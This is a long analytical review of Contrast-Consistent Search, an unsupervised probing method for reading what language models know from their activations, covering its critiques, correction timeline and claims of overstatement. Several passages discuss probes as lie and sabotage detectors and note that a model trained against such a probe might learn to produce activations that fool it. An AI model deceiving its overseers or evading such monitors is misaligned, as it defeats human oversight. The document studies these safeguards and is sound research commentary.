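Even if CCS fails, a model's activations could still contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The original paper suggested that they do, since CCS beat zero-shot answers by four points. In 2023, Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper and colleagues studied why probes and answers disagree, and found that in many cases the probes were better calibrated on uncertain questions. A probe can therefore do better than a model's answers even if the model isn't hiding anything.

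Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example. They asked small models from the Qwen3 family whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and half of them did. The smallest model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A supervised probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964 on forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data. The model's activations therefore appear to carry far more information about whether a conclusion follows than its answers do.

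But before a model answers, it computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no". Villuri and colleagues subtracted one from the other and used the difference to rank the conclusions. Nearly all of the missing knowledge was there:

| Parameters | Accuracy of the model's answers | AUROC of the yes/no difference | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
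| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's difference was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was always above zero, so the answer was always "yes". Moving the threshold, which means fitting a single number, raised accuracy to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. (The largest model's accuracy was low for another reason, as 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no".)

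This result shows how misleading a comparison with raw answers, such as Byun and Baker's, can be. It does not account for the four-point gain that Burns and colleagues reported, because they had used a calibrated baseline.

Villuri and colleagues then let the models write their own conclusions. On the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, including length and completeness, predicted correctness 12 to 13 points better than activations did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could spot without examining activations. The tasks were synthetic and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

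Other results from late 2026 suggest that activations add little once the comparison is fair. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined activations with information from a model's outputs and measured how much the activations improved error detection. On one task, where the baseline was already close to perfect, AUROC rose by 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for another. On multiple-choice questions, it rose by 0.029 and 0.060. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero.

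*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with simple facts about the prompt, such as the category of the question. The probe predicted correctness about 2.4 points better overall and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions, but both differences were within the noise. The paper's plausible explanation is that a model's activations must contain information about refusal because they produce it, but they need not represent whether an answer is correct, since that depends on the world.

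Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues made a different comparison in *Masked by Consensus*, to test whether a model's activations contain private knowledge about its own correctness. They trained classifiers on activations from the question to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. In the standard test, another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own. The researchers suspected this was because models tend to get the same questions right, which would keep the standard test from revealing private knowledge even if it existed.

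On the other side, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. In some tests the linear model did better even without labels for the statistic it was estimating, which suggests that the labels don't fully explain its advantage. The result held for language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before it answers.

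Armstrong and colleagues reported even larger gains. They averaged the difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers over fifty questions, and used the resulting direction to choose among answers. On a set of school science questions, this beat the model's own ranking by up to 32 points. But their baseline scored each answer separately by how likely the model was to produce its text, which is a weak test of what the model would choose if it saw all the options. They also used a direction learned from the science questions to choose among five answers the model had written to each trivia question. This scored 0.7 points lower than taking the model's default answer, which they blamed on the different format of the answers.

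An unplanned result from Laurito and colleagues is perhaps the best recent evidence for probes that need no labels. When they repeated the DeepMind test with the anti-capitalist Alice, the prompt reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39%. Imitating Alice was arguably the right response, since the prompt asked what she would say. But the model's activations clearly retained the correct answer, because PCA still classified all the company texts correctly and most CCS probes did well. The researchers thought Mistral might be too small to represent Alice's opinion as clearly as Chinchilla had, so the advantage might not hold in larger models.

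The size of the probe's advantage seems to depend on the question. On three standard sets of questions, Cho and colleagues found that asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a probe reading its activations. The gap was large only on TruthfulQA, where asking gave 0.48 and the probe gave 0.93. The model is confidently wrong on many of those questions, which is where a safety researcher would want a probe to help. But the probe had learned from labelled examples of the same kind, and CCS was meant to work without such labels.

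### Truth directions on new tasks

If a model had one direction for truth, researchers could find it on easy questions and use it on hard ones. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other sets of questions, where the average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model. On a fourth set the probes did worse than chance, scoring between 0.18 and 0.47, although a new probe trained on that set reached 0.99. The directions learned from TruthfulQA and from the fourth set were almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08.

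Training on several datasets at once raised Mistral-7B's average on the new questions from 0.39 to 0.81, and Qwen2-7B's from 0.66 to 0.91. The three GPT-2 models hardly improved. They were the smallest models tested and the only ones without instruction tuning, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

Others have found the same pattern. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) concluded that models encode information about whether their answers are true, but that detectors generalise only to tasks that need similar skills. Armstrong and colleagues found that most pairs of directions learned from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular. A direction learned from the science questions worked on history but reduced accuracy on sentence completion by 11 to 27 points.

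Roger's toy example shows that probes at right angles can give identical answers, which is a reason not to read too much into the angles. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence. It means that even a CCS probe that separates correct from incorrect answers on one dataset may be detecting something specific to that dataset.

Schouten and Bloem's method suggests one way this happens. They gave it four statements about each city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". It found three directions at right angles to each other. One separated true statements from false ones, one tracked whether the statement would be true without the "not", and one tracked whether the "not" was there. The first two directions match on plain statements, so a probe trained only on those could learn either. If it learns the second, it will fail on negated statements, as Azaria and Mitchell's did.

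Some false statements may leave no distinctive trace in a model's activations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Standard detectors failed on one class of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), whose activations largely overlapped with those of factual answers. Another class formed separate clusters and was easy to detect.

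### Detecting lies instead of errors

A lie differs from an error because the model has the right information but outputs something else. In principle, this makes lies a better target for a probe, since the activations should contain something for it to detect. It also makes asking the model whether it lied an obvious baseline.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses this baseline. After a response, the model is asked a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and its score is the log-probability of admitting the lie minus that of denying it. The score can therefore reveal a lie even when the model denies it, if the admission was nearly as likely. The paper reports that probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model does not put into words. Its probes range from linear classifiers on a single token to larger ones that combine six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange,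 and so use far more information than a CCS probe.

The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained did much worse on unfamiliar cases. Differences in the models, lies or probes could each explain the contrast. Both sets of detectors learned from examples that researchers had labelled. They may prove useful as safeguards, but they do not solve the problem that motivated CCS.

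## Speed, venue and cost of the corrections

All the main objections to CCS were public within 54 weeks of the paper's release. Most appeared as forum posts or preprints, and some required little more than a careful reading of the paper. The critics included a team at Google (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues) and two people who described themselves as new to alignment research, Angsten and Hays, who wrote *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023).

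The table counts days from 7 December 2022, when Burns and colleagues posted the first version of their paper. It gives a range where only the month or week of a critique is certain.

| Critique | Date | Days after release | Where it appeared | What it took | What it weakened | Known response from the CCS authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huben | December 2022 | 24 at most | Blog and forum | Reading | The idea that a model has few truth-like features | Burns answered by email |
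| Roger | 13–19 March 2023 | 96–102 | Forum | Released code, new runs | The 50% baseline, the uniqueness of the direction | Burns and Ye answered questions; Burns replied in public |
| Emmons | May 2023 | 145–175 | Forum | Reading | The need for the consistency loss | Burns gave feedback |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | 30 June 2023 | 205 | Preprint, forum, journal | New data and runs | Generalisation to plain negated statements | None known |
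| Bashkansky and colleagues | July 2023 | 206–236 | Workshop | New runs | The need for labels in the sign choice | None known |
| Angsten and Hays | 5 August 2023 | 241 | Forum | New runs on original datasets | Independence from the balance of answers | None known |
| Fry and colleagues | 1 November 2023 | 329 | Preprint, workshop | New loss, new runs | The need for this exact loss | None known |
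| Mallen and Belrose | 2 December 2023 | 360 | Preprint | 24 fine-tuned models | The benefit of training without labels | None known |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 15 December 2023 | 373 | Preprint, forum | Two proofs, new runs | The claim that the loss picks out knowledge | Burns commented on drafts |

The amount of work doesn't explain the order of the corrections. Roger ran new experiments and published about 14 weeks after the paper. Emmons relied on figures already in the paper, and his post came out about five months after it. The dates don't show how long anyone worked, because the critics started at different times.

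### Peer review and the published record

Peer reviewers read the work before most other people did. In the December preprint, Burns and colleagues thank anonymous reviewers for feedback on earlier versions, and they presented the paper as a conference poster in May 2023. The version they released after the reviewers' feedback still had only one sentence on the choice of sign, no random-probe baseline, and no test of whether other directions would perform as well.

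Reviewers normally judge a paper without running its code, so it would be unfair to expect them to have found everything Roger found. But anyone could see the scoring rule in the text, and choosing the sign on the training data would have been an easy revision.

One of Roger's points did reach the conference version, which labels the first figure as training data. In March 2023 Burns promised to make the same change to the preprint "soon", but its second version came out on 2 March 2024, about fifty weeks later and eleven weeks after the DeepMind paper. Until then, people who downloaded the preprint got the original figure.

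Levinstein and Herrmann's paper took the longest to be formally published, appearing in the July 2025 issue of *Philosophical Studies* two years after the preprint. The article's permanent identifier includes the year 2023, which suggests that the journal had begun processing it by then, so part of the delay may have been a wait for a place in an issue. The journal version also reverses the preprint's order of argument, beginning with whether language models could have beliefs at all instead of with the experiments.

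Two of the other critiques appeared at workshops, which usually review papers less strictly than the main conference. Bashkansky and colleagues presented theirs in July 2023 at a workshop on deploying generative AI, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Fry and colleagues presented theirs that December at a workshop on socially responsible language models at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the most extensive critique of the original peer-reviewed paper, seems to have had no formal peer review, since Google DeepMind's publication page lists only a preprint server as its venue.

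Formal corrections are often slow in other fields too. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, studied 2,047 retracted articles in a biomedical database. Journals took an average of 33 months to retract them, or 24 months for articles published after 2002. The comparison with CCS is loose, because a retraction withdraws a paper, often after an investigation, and nobody suggested that CCS deserved one. The figure for newer articles is also too low, because it leaves out those that journals had yet to retract. Still, all nine critiques of CCS appeared in about half that time.

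Machine-learning conferences have no standard place for work of this kind. In a June 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They pointed out that reviewers inevitably accept some flawed papers and that conferences lack a robust way to correct the record afterwards. They also discussed how the track might review submissions and what could go wrong, and included a sample critique of a paper from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations.

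A track like this would probably not have sped up the corrections to CCS, since conferences usually take months to review and present a paper. Emmons's post has no new experiments and Roger's mostly tests someone else's method, so neither fits easily into a conference that rewards novelty. The main benefit of a track would have been visibility, since later authors who cite CCS in passing might have been more likely to find a published refutation than a forum post.

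### What the forum record adds and loses

Critics could revise their corrections on the forums. Filan objected to Levinstein and Herrmann's account of linear probes, and they narrowed their claim in response. Farquhar and colleagues later added a marked edit to their post, conceding that training with labels is probably feasible in many ordinary cases and is a good place to start. Their original text had stressed how hard it would be to label what a model knows.

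LessWrong also has a yearly review, in which users reassess older posts to see which have lasted. This process produced the January 2024 review of Burns's essay. The reviewer spent about eight hours on it, half of them rereading the paper and remembering earlier work, and covered the scoring rule, the role of the contrast pairs and most of the follow-up studies. Eight hours is little time for a fairly complete assessment, though by then other people had done the experiments.

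But useful explanations can end up where few readers will look. The DeepMind team's account of how a linear probe could find "Banana" is in a comment thread under their post. Marks, who had asked about it, thought the paper should probably discuss the point. Someone who read only the December paper could easily have been as puzzled as he was.

Roger's post had a wider audience on the forum. By the end of November 2023, a popular critique of interpretability research and a broad survey of alignment work had both linked to it. Obscurity alone is therefore less likely to explain why later papers lack random-probe baselines, although researchers outside the forum may never have seen either article.

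### Why the critics could work quickly

The experiments needed little compute because CCS leaves the language model unchanged. Running the model on all the texts takes the most compute, but a researcher can then save the activations and test as many probes on them as they like.

The original datasets contained 9,500 questions, with about nine phrasings of each and two texts per phrasing:

9,500 × 9 × 2 = 171,000 texts per model

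UnifiedQA has 11 billion parameters. A model of that size performs roughly 22 billion arithmetic operations for each token it processes, or about half as many if only its encoder runs. A linear probe on the encoder has 1,024 weights, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per text. Scoring one random probe on every text therefore takes

171,000 × 1,024 × 2 ≈ 0.35 billion operations

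This is about a thirtieth of what the encoder needs for a single token.

Training takes more compute, but still little compared with running the encoder. Running 20 rounds of recursive CCS on one dataset with 600 training questions, with ten tries per round and 1,000 passes per try, would take roughly 9 trillion operations, about as many as the encoder uses to read 800 tokens, or a few film reviews. These estimates ignore the time needed to move data and, more importantly, to write and debug the code.

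Access to the models also mattered. Burns and colleagues used models that anyone could download, so Roger and the students could work with the same ones. The DeepMind team got its most striking results on Chinchilla, which Google has not released. When Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce one of those results on other models, they had no way to check it on Chinchilla.

The released code helped critics despite its bugs. Without it, they would have had to guess at details such as the prompts and where to read the activations, and a failure to reproduce the results would have been easier to dismiss. Roger recommended his repaired version of the code or EleutherAI's library to anyone who wanted to work on CCS.

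Burns was also unusually helpful to his critics, which probably prevented some mistakes. Without his answer about the first figure, for example, Roger might have treated the difference between training and test data as a failed replication.

Most of the interested readers also used the same forum for people working on alignment, where Burns had posted *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* and where much of the criticism appeared. The group was small, and the same people were involved in several of the papers and posts. Nora Belrose suggested recursive CCS to Roger and the variance derivation to Emmons, was thanked by both the philosophers and the DeepMind team, and co-wrote the paper on models trained to make mistakes. Farquhar gave feedback on Emmons's post seven months before his own team's paper came out.

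The critiques were therefore not fully independent. People in a close group can spread a good idea quickly, but they can also overlook the same problem, and this group took five months to notice why the PCA comparison mattered.

A simpler explanation for much of the speed is that CCS was famous. The forum editor who selected the DeepMind team's post for wider circulation said people had often described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in practical alignment research. The editor knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start working in this direction. A method with that many potential users will attract people who test it. Plenty of papers have open models, public code and helpful authors, yet nobody checks them. One case can't show how much each factor contributed, but I expect attention to matter more than any of the others.

 

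### The proof that took a year

The shortest correction, a proof that the CCS loss allows any division of the questions, took the longest to arrive. It needs two lines of algebra and no data, but it appeared 373 days after the paper.

People had come close much earlier. Huben's noisy yes/no feature, from December 2022, was a special case in which the probe sorts questions by something other than truth. In June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann argued that many properties besides truth are coherent. Neither went on to use arbitrary labels that correspond to no property.

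The way Burns and colleagues motivated CCS may have discouraged people from examining the loss itself. They argued that few features inside a language model besides truth would be consistent under negation. A reader who found this claim about models plausible had little reason to ask what the loss would allow in principle. The accuracy figures also suggested that the method was finding something related to the truth.

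The DeepMind team wanted to use the method as a deception detector, and did not set out to criticize its loss. They published the theorems together with their experiments, so the proof may have existed for some time before December. They had good reason to wait, because the theorems don't establish what a linear probe learns in practice, which the planted-feature tests addressed.

### Checks that would have caught the problems

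For most of the problems, Burns and colleagues could have run an inexpensive check before release. The costs below are rough estimates for one model and exclude the time needed to write the code.

| Problem | Check | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random probes do well on easy datasets | Score probes with untrained weights | Seconds, using saved activations |
| The loss can be high on new questions | Report the loss on the test set | Almost nothing |
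| Scores can't fall below 50% | Choose the sign on training questions | A few labels, which the datasets already had |
| Many directions are about equally accurate | Train further probes at right angles and compare their answers | Minutes |
| The consistency loss adds little | Run PCA on contrast differences | None, since the paper included it |
| The loss allows any division of the questions | Put arbitrary labels into the formula | A few minutes with a pen |
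| Unequal numbers of each answer reduce accuracy | Drop some questions and retrain | Minutes, using saved activations |
| CCS can find an irrelevant feature | Add random words to one dataset | About 2,000 new texts |
| CCS can fail on plain negated statements | Test statements paired with their negations | About 2,300 new texts, plus writing them |
| Nobody knew how CCS would handle a model with known false outputs | Fine-tune models to make known mistakes | New training runs and a new dataset |

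The planted-feature test changes the texts, so it needs new activations. For 1,000 film reviews in a single phrasing, it needs 2,000 texts, a little over 1% of the 171,000 that each model had already processed. The negation test is about the same size, judging by the 1,162 pairs in Levinstein and Herrmann's largest training set. Levinstein and Herrmann could borrow statements from Azaria and Mitchell, whose paper came out in April 2023, but Burns and colleagues would have had to write or collect their own.

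Fixing the sign choice would have taken few labels. If a probe is 71% accurate with the right sign, a majority vote over 25 labelled questions picks that sign about 99% of the time. If the probe is 55% accurate, the vote picks the wrong sign about 31% of the time, and the probe then scores 45%. The original rule would have reported 55% whichever sign the vote picked. A fairer rule would therefore have changed the strong results very little and made the weak ones look weaker.

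Some of these checks were easier to think of than others. Researchers already used random baselines for probes and routinely reported loss on test data. The need for balanced answers is much less obvious. The planted-feature test also looks simpler in hindsight than it would have in 2022, when people expected normalisation to remove irrelevant differences between the two texts.

The correction in the last row of the table took more work than the others, because Mallen and Belrose had to design a task and fine-tune their own models before they could test any probes. It was reasonable to leave that work to a later paper, but not the work of scoring a few random probes.

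## Healthy self-correction or overclaiming

Burns and colleagues left out several easy checks, but that doesn't by itself mean they overclaimed. There are at least three ways to read the episode. Perhaps little went wrong, and the authors published a promising prototype that other people then tested, as they should. Perhaps the authors described their results too boldly. Or perhaps they were careful enough and their readers exaggerated. Deciding between these readings requires comparing what the authors wrote with what they knew in December 2022, and then with what people repeated.

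### The abstract and the results

The abstract makes stronger claims than the rest of the paper. The table lists five claims from the abstract, what Burns and colleagues already knew that qualified each one, and where they wrote it down.

| Claim in the abstract | What they knew in December 2022 | Where they wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| CCS works by finding a logically consistent direction | PCA came within about two points without the CCS loss | Introduction and end of the results |
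| It beats zero-shot accuracy by 4% across six models | The average covers five models, and CCS did worse on one of them | Main results |
| It stays accurate when models are prompted to answer incorrectly | The prompt seriously misled only one model | Main text, with figures in an appendix |
| It is purely unsupervised | They chose the sign using the test labels | One sentence in the method section |
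| It is a step towards finding what models know | The tests couldn't separate a model's beliefs from human opinion | Burns's companion essay |

Someone who read the whole paper closely could have corrected four of these claims. For the last, they needed the essay.

The claim about logical consistency is the most serious overstatement, because Burns knew from developing the method that other approaches worked. He described the order of events in a comment under his essay. His experiments showed no sign of success for a while, until he got a version based on PCA to work some of the time. He then improved on it with the clustering method. He only later came to think of these methods as looking for a direction with consistency properties, which led him to CCS. The logic of negation was therefore partly an interpretation of methods that already worked.

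The sentence in the abstract is partly defensible, because PCA on contrast differences also rewards consistency, so both methods could be said to look for consistent directions. But Burns and colleagues didn't report whether the probes were consistent on new questions, and Roger later found that the probes sometimes did worse on the CCS loss than a constant guess.

The claim to use no labels is true of training the probe, but Burns and colleagues used labels to balance the datasets and choose the sign. They also gave RoBERTa and DeBERTa extra training on a labelled dataset of sentence pairs so that the zero-shot baseline would work, and ran CCS on the same modified models. They reported in an appendix that CCS didn't need this step. The extra training can't explain CCS's advantage over zero-shot either, since CCS did 2.2 points better than zero-shot on DeBERTa and 2.2 points worse on RoBERTa.

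Designing the method probably took labels too. Burns recalled that he had to get many details right before he saw any real signal, and the obvious way to check for signal is to compare a probe's answers with the correct ones. One reader suggested that "contrastive" would be more precise than "unsupervised", because finding texts that contrast in the right way can be as hard as labelling them. Burns replied that he thought of the method as both contrastive and unsupervised.

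Whether the word "knowledge" overclaims is harder to judge. Burns and colleagues define their goal as answering each question correctly without relying on correct model outputs or outside labels, and by that definition the accuracy scores measure success. But the title and abstract are about what a model knows, and Burns guessed that the models of the time might represent only a rough version of what a person would say is true. If he was right, CCS could at best have found human opinion in those models.

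### What Burns ruled out

Burns published his essay about a week after the paper, for readers who already cared about alignment. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, he listed six things that he did not think the paper showed:

- that future models will represent truth in a simple way even when people don't know the answer
- that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense
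- that researchers can distinguish a model's beliefs from what a person would say
- that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge
- that it can detect lies by an actively deceptive model, such as one playing the negotiation game Diplomacy
- that it is a polished method ready for use.

Much of the later criticism was already on this list. A year later, the DeepMind team argued that nobody had shown that CCS recovers a model's own knowledge rather than a simulated person's. Burns had already accepted that the paper could not distinguish the two, though he was far more hopeful than they were that later work could.

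Burns also raised a problem that most critics didn't discuss. A future model might have superhuman knowledge that it doesn't connect to language, just as MuZero, a game-playing system, has superhuman concepts of strategy that aren't tied to words. The future model's activations might then never represent whether a sentence is true, so no probe could read it from them. Burns thought developers could probably avoid this by prompting or training the model differently.

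The rest of the essay is less cautious than the list. Burns loosely compared the results to "unsupervised mind reading". He also suggested that if future models represented their beliefs the way current models represent truth-like features, CCS would have a chance of finding those beliefs without being biased towards human opinion. But nothing in the loss favours either the model's beliefs or human opinion, so the outcome depends on which feature is more prominent. In a model trained on human text, that could easily be human opinion.

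Roger's post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, gives another reason not to treat the essay as purely the careful version. It compared five of Burns's statements, all from the essay, with what the paper had measured. One was that CCS "accurately classifies text as true or false", although the main experiments had tested only questions followed directly by an answer. Another was a warning that CCS might find the wrong truth-like feature. Roger pointed out that even this warning implies CCS finds truth-like features, which the test loss gave reason to doubt.

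Burns also agreed with a reader who worried in the comments that CCS would not be robust enough to train against. If developers rewarded a model whenever the probe rated its statements as true, the model might learn to produce activations that got this rating even when the statements were false. Burns said he had forgotten to mention this, but he still thought the method would be useful without that kind of training.

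Burns regarded low accuracy mainly as an engineering problem, with plenty of easy improvements still to make. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the core questions were quantitative, so weak results also weakened the evidence for the underlying idea. Schouten and Bloem's results on COPA later gave the commenter's view some support. The most prominent consistent direction in that dataset tracked how pleasant the answers were, so the low accuracy there came at least partly from ambiguity in the objective, which tuning the same loss would not remove.

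### Lawrence Chan's review

In the long review of January 2024, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that the results were "somewhat overstated" and that, in hindsight, the original version of CCS did not look especially promising for eliciting knowledge. His main complaint about the presentation was that the abstract and introduction suggest that logical consistency explains the results, when he was fairly confident that the contrast pairs do. He also thought that choosing the sign on the test set weakened the repeated claims to use no labels, though he called this a nitpick.

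Chan was otherwise quite positive. He had expected CCS to fail and was pleasantly surprised by the result, which helped persuade him that alignment researchers should try simple experiments even when they expect them to fail. He credited Burns with doing empirical work that others had been sceptical of. He considered the essay much more nuanced than the paper, praised its account of what the paper did and did not show, and wished more academic researchers would write such essays.

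In a footnote, Chan added that a fairer baseline would lower the headline numbers significantly but the results would generally hold up. He gave no figures and based this on reports from collaborators and on Roger's random probes. If the only change were to choose one sign using the training questions, the drop should usually be small, because even a probe at chance gains only about two points from the original rule on 400 test questions. The drop could be larger if the correct sign differed from one phrasing of a question to another. A probe that scored 70% on one phrasing and 30% on the next would average 50% with a single sign, but 70% if the researchers chose the better sign for each.

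The review mostly summarizes other people's evidence rather than testing anything new. Chan ran no code, said that linear probing was not his area, and had not had time to work through the DeepMind proofs fully. He was also not a complete outsider, since he had given feedback on Emmons's post and accepted its main argument. His verdict of "somewhat overstated" still seems about right for the paper, because its individual results were mostly sound and the problem was how the authors framed them.

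### What readers took away

Two replies to Chan's review put more of the blame on readers. One commenter thought many people had "dramatically overrated" the results because they misunderstood what Burns and colleagues had done and why it worked, and expected it to work in many cases where it didn't. The commenter liked the ideas in the essay, but thought they had spread much further than they would have if people had understood the experiments. Another agreed that people had overrated CCS, but no more than other work that had gone viral in the same community. The first commenter accepted this but said the misconceptions about CCS had lasted longer, probably because its conceptual ideas had held up.

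There is plenty of evidence of enthusiasm for the paper. Chan recalled that OpenAI's alignment team was very excited, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI who is usually a severe critic of alignment proposals, called it "Very Dignified Work!" By the end of March 2023, at least ten forum posts had linked to Burns's essay, but only Roger's was mainly a test of the method. Another, *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, came from a training programme for alignment researchers and set out a theoretical framework for extending the approach. It called the paper very cool and described it as a way to do unsupervised mind reading.

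Burns himself had written that the result was "(loosely) kind of like" mind reading, but the hedge had disappeared by February. Emmons kept hearing from other researchers that CCS worked because it searched for logical consistency, an explanation that also matches the abstract. Looking back, one reader admitted that the loss function had a certain "mystique". This reader's hope had rested mostly on the idea that researchers could specify a concept such as truth by building its properties into a loss, and the PCA scores largely ended that hope.

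So readers did exaggerate, but in these cases they started from the authors' own words. The release announcement was especially unqualified. According to a blogger's copy dated 7 December 2022, Burns and colleagues said they could identify whether text is true or false directly from a model's unlabelled activations. Someone who read only this and the abstract would have had little reason to think that PCA did nearly as well or that nobody had tested the method on lies.

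Readers were responsible for other misunderstandings. Burns had warned in the essay that CCS sometimes scored at chance and seemed less reliable on models like GPT-J, so anyone who expected it to work everywhere was ignoring him. One commenter under the essay admitted to needing the paper's appendix and a friend's help to understand the experiment, but still found the research direction promising because most of the essay's argument did not seem to depend on the experiment. That was a reasonable way to read a forward-looking essay, but it also shows how support for a research programme can grow without much scrutiny of its first result.

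Within weeks of the CCS paper's release, Huben concluded in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* that it was very much an open question whether CCS could improve its scores or be put to productive use. He reached this conclusion by reading carefully and emailing Burns about one of his concerns, without running any experiments. It would have needed little revision a year later.

### How the authors responded

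The best argument that the episode was healthy self-correction is how Burns treated criticism. He had published the PCA scores and the code that critics later used, he accepted several of Roger's findings, and he commented on drafts of the DeepMind paper even though it was largely an argument against his method. The critics also built on each other's work. For example, the DeepMind team adopted Roger's random-probe baseline.

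Burns seems to have overstated his result in December and responded generously to criticism in March. His generosity doesn't settle whether the original claims were too strong. It is better evidence about his motives, because someone who wanted to protect an inflated claim would have had little reason to print the PCA scores or help Roger interpret the code.

The formal record changed much less than the discussion did. When Burns and colleagues revised the preprint in March 2024, every major critique had been public for at least eleven weeks. Yet their new abstract still described CCS as purely unsupervised, reported a 4% gain across six models, and explained the method by logical consistency. The revision probably reproduced their conference text from a year earlier, so they may simply not have revisited the abstract. But most people who find CCS through a citation will read that abstract,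 and few will find the comments.

### The cost of a year

It is difficult to say how much work the delay wasted, because nobody has counted. The forum editor's figure of dozens of people who had wanted to work in this direction is one person's recollection, and those people may not have spent months on it. If thirty people had each spent a month on CCS before giving it up, the total would be two and a half years of labour, which is substantial for a small field.

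The clearest case is the DeepMind team, whose deception detector never worked well enough. They returned to their earlier view that completely solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge was somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible". They had learned almost nothing from CCS about the prospects for a full solution, and they still considered partial solutions hard but possible.

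But they and others also produced useful work, much of which applies to methods unrelated to CCS. The DeepMind team proposed that developers of later methods should at least show that the feature they find isn't also associated with properties other than knowledge, and that it belongs to this particular agent's knowledge and not to knowledge in general. Mallen and Belrose built models that make known errors, and researchers can use these models to test any probe. The argument about "Banana" drew attention to models' ability to represent exclusive-ors.

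The effort people put into the loss function was probably the easiest to avoid. Fry and colleagues designed a new loss and concluded that the exact choice was not essential, which the PCA scores had suggested eleven months earlier. If the original abstract had said that simpler methods did nearly as well, more people might have studied the contrast pairs instead.

It is less clear that better disclosure would have prevented the rest. The PCA comparison was in the paper for five months before Emmons drew attention to it. A random-probe baseline on the next page might have been overlooked too, unless the authors had also changed how they summarised the results.

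### Burns after CCS

Burns moved to OpenAI and worked with colleagues on what they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They published their first results on 14 December 2023, one day before the DeepMind paper on CCS. The experiments addressed the problem that had motivated CCS, how to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than the people supervising it, but they used imperfect labels, whereas CCS used none. The researchers fine-tuned a large model on labels produced by a much smaller one and measured how far the large model outperformed the small one. In their best-known experiment, GPT-4 was fine-tuned on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 and reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

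One of their techniques resembles the confidence term, one of the two terms in the CCS loss. It rewards the large model for agreeing with a rounded-off version of its own answers, so that it can confidently disagree with the small model's mistakes. The confidence term similarly pushes a probe's outputs away from 0.5, and Schouten and Bloem found that it matters more than the consistency term.

The change of direction doesn't show that Burns had given up on CCS. Researchers often change projects when they change jobs, and his essay had described CCS as one possible part of a larger plan. He doesn't appear to have published anything looking back on the method. His most detailed public response to criticism is his reply to Roger in March 2023, which came before Emmons's post, the tests on negated statements and the DeepMind proofs.

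### Evidence that could settle it

Burns's current view would help to judge the overclaiming charge, as would the drafts and experiments that preceded the paper. If he and his co-authors had already seen random probes do well on easy datasets, leaving this out would count against them. The only known evidence suggests they had not, since Burns remembered a check in one narrow setting where random probes scored close to chance. Drafts could also show whether the abstract once mentioned PCA and, if so, why the authors removed it.

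To find out how far readers inflated the claims, someone would have needed to ask them in early 2023 what CCS had shown and whether they had read the pitch, the abstract, the paper or the essay. If people who had read the whole paper answered accurately and people who had read only the abstract did not, the abstract would be the main cause. If both groups made the same mistakes, those mistakes would have more to do with what the community wanted to believe. The existing testimony comes mostly from critics and forum regulars, several of whom wrote after the DeepMind paper had changed opinions.

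To judge whether the correction was unusually healthy, we would need to compare CCS with other methods that became popular in the same community at about the same time. We would need to know how soon someone re-ran each method, whether its authors helped, and how many later users repeated the original claim. The two commenters who agreed that CCS was no more overrated than other viral work gave none of this information and named no other examples.
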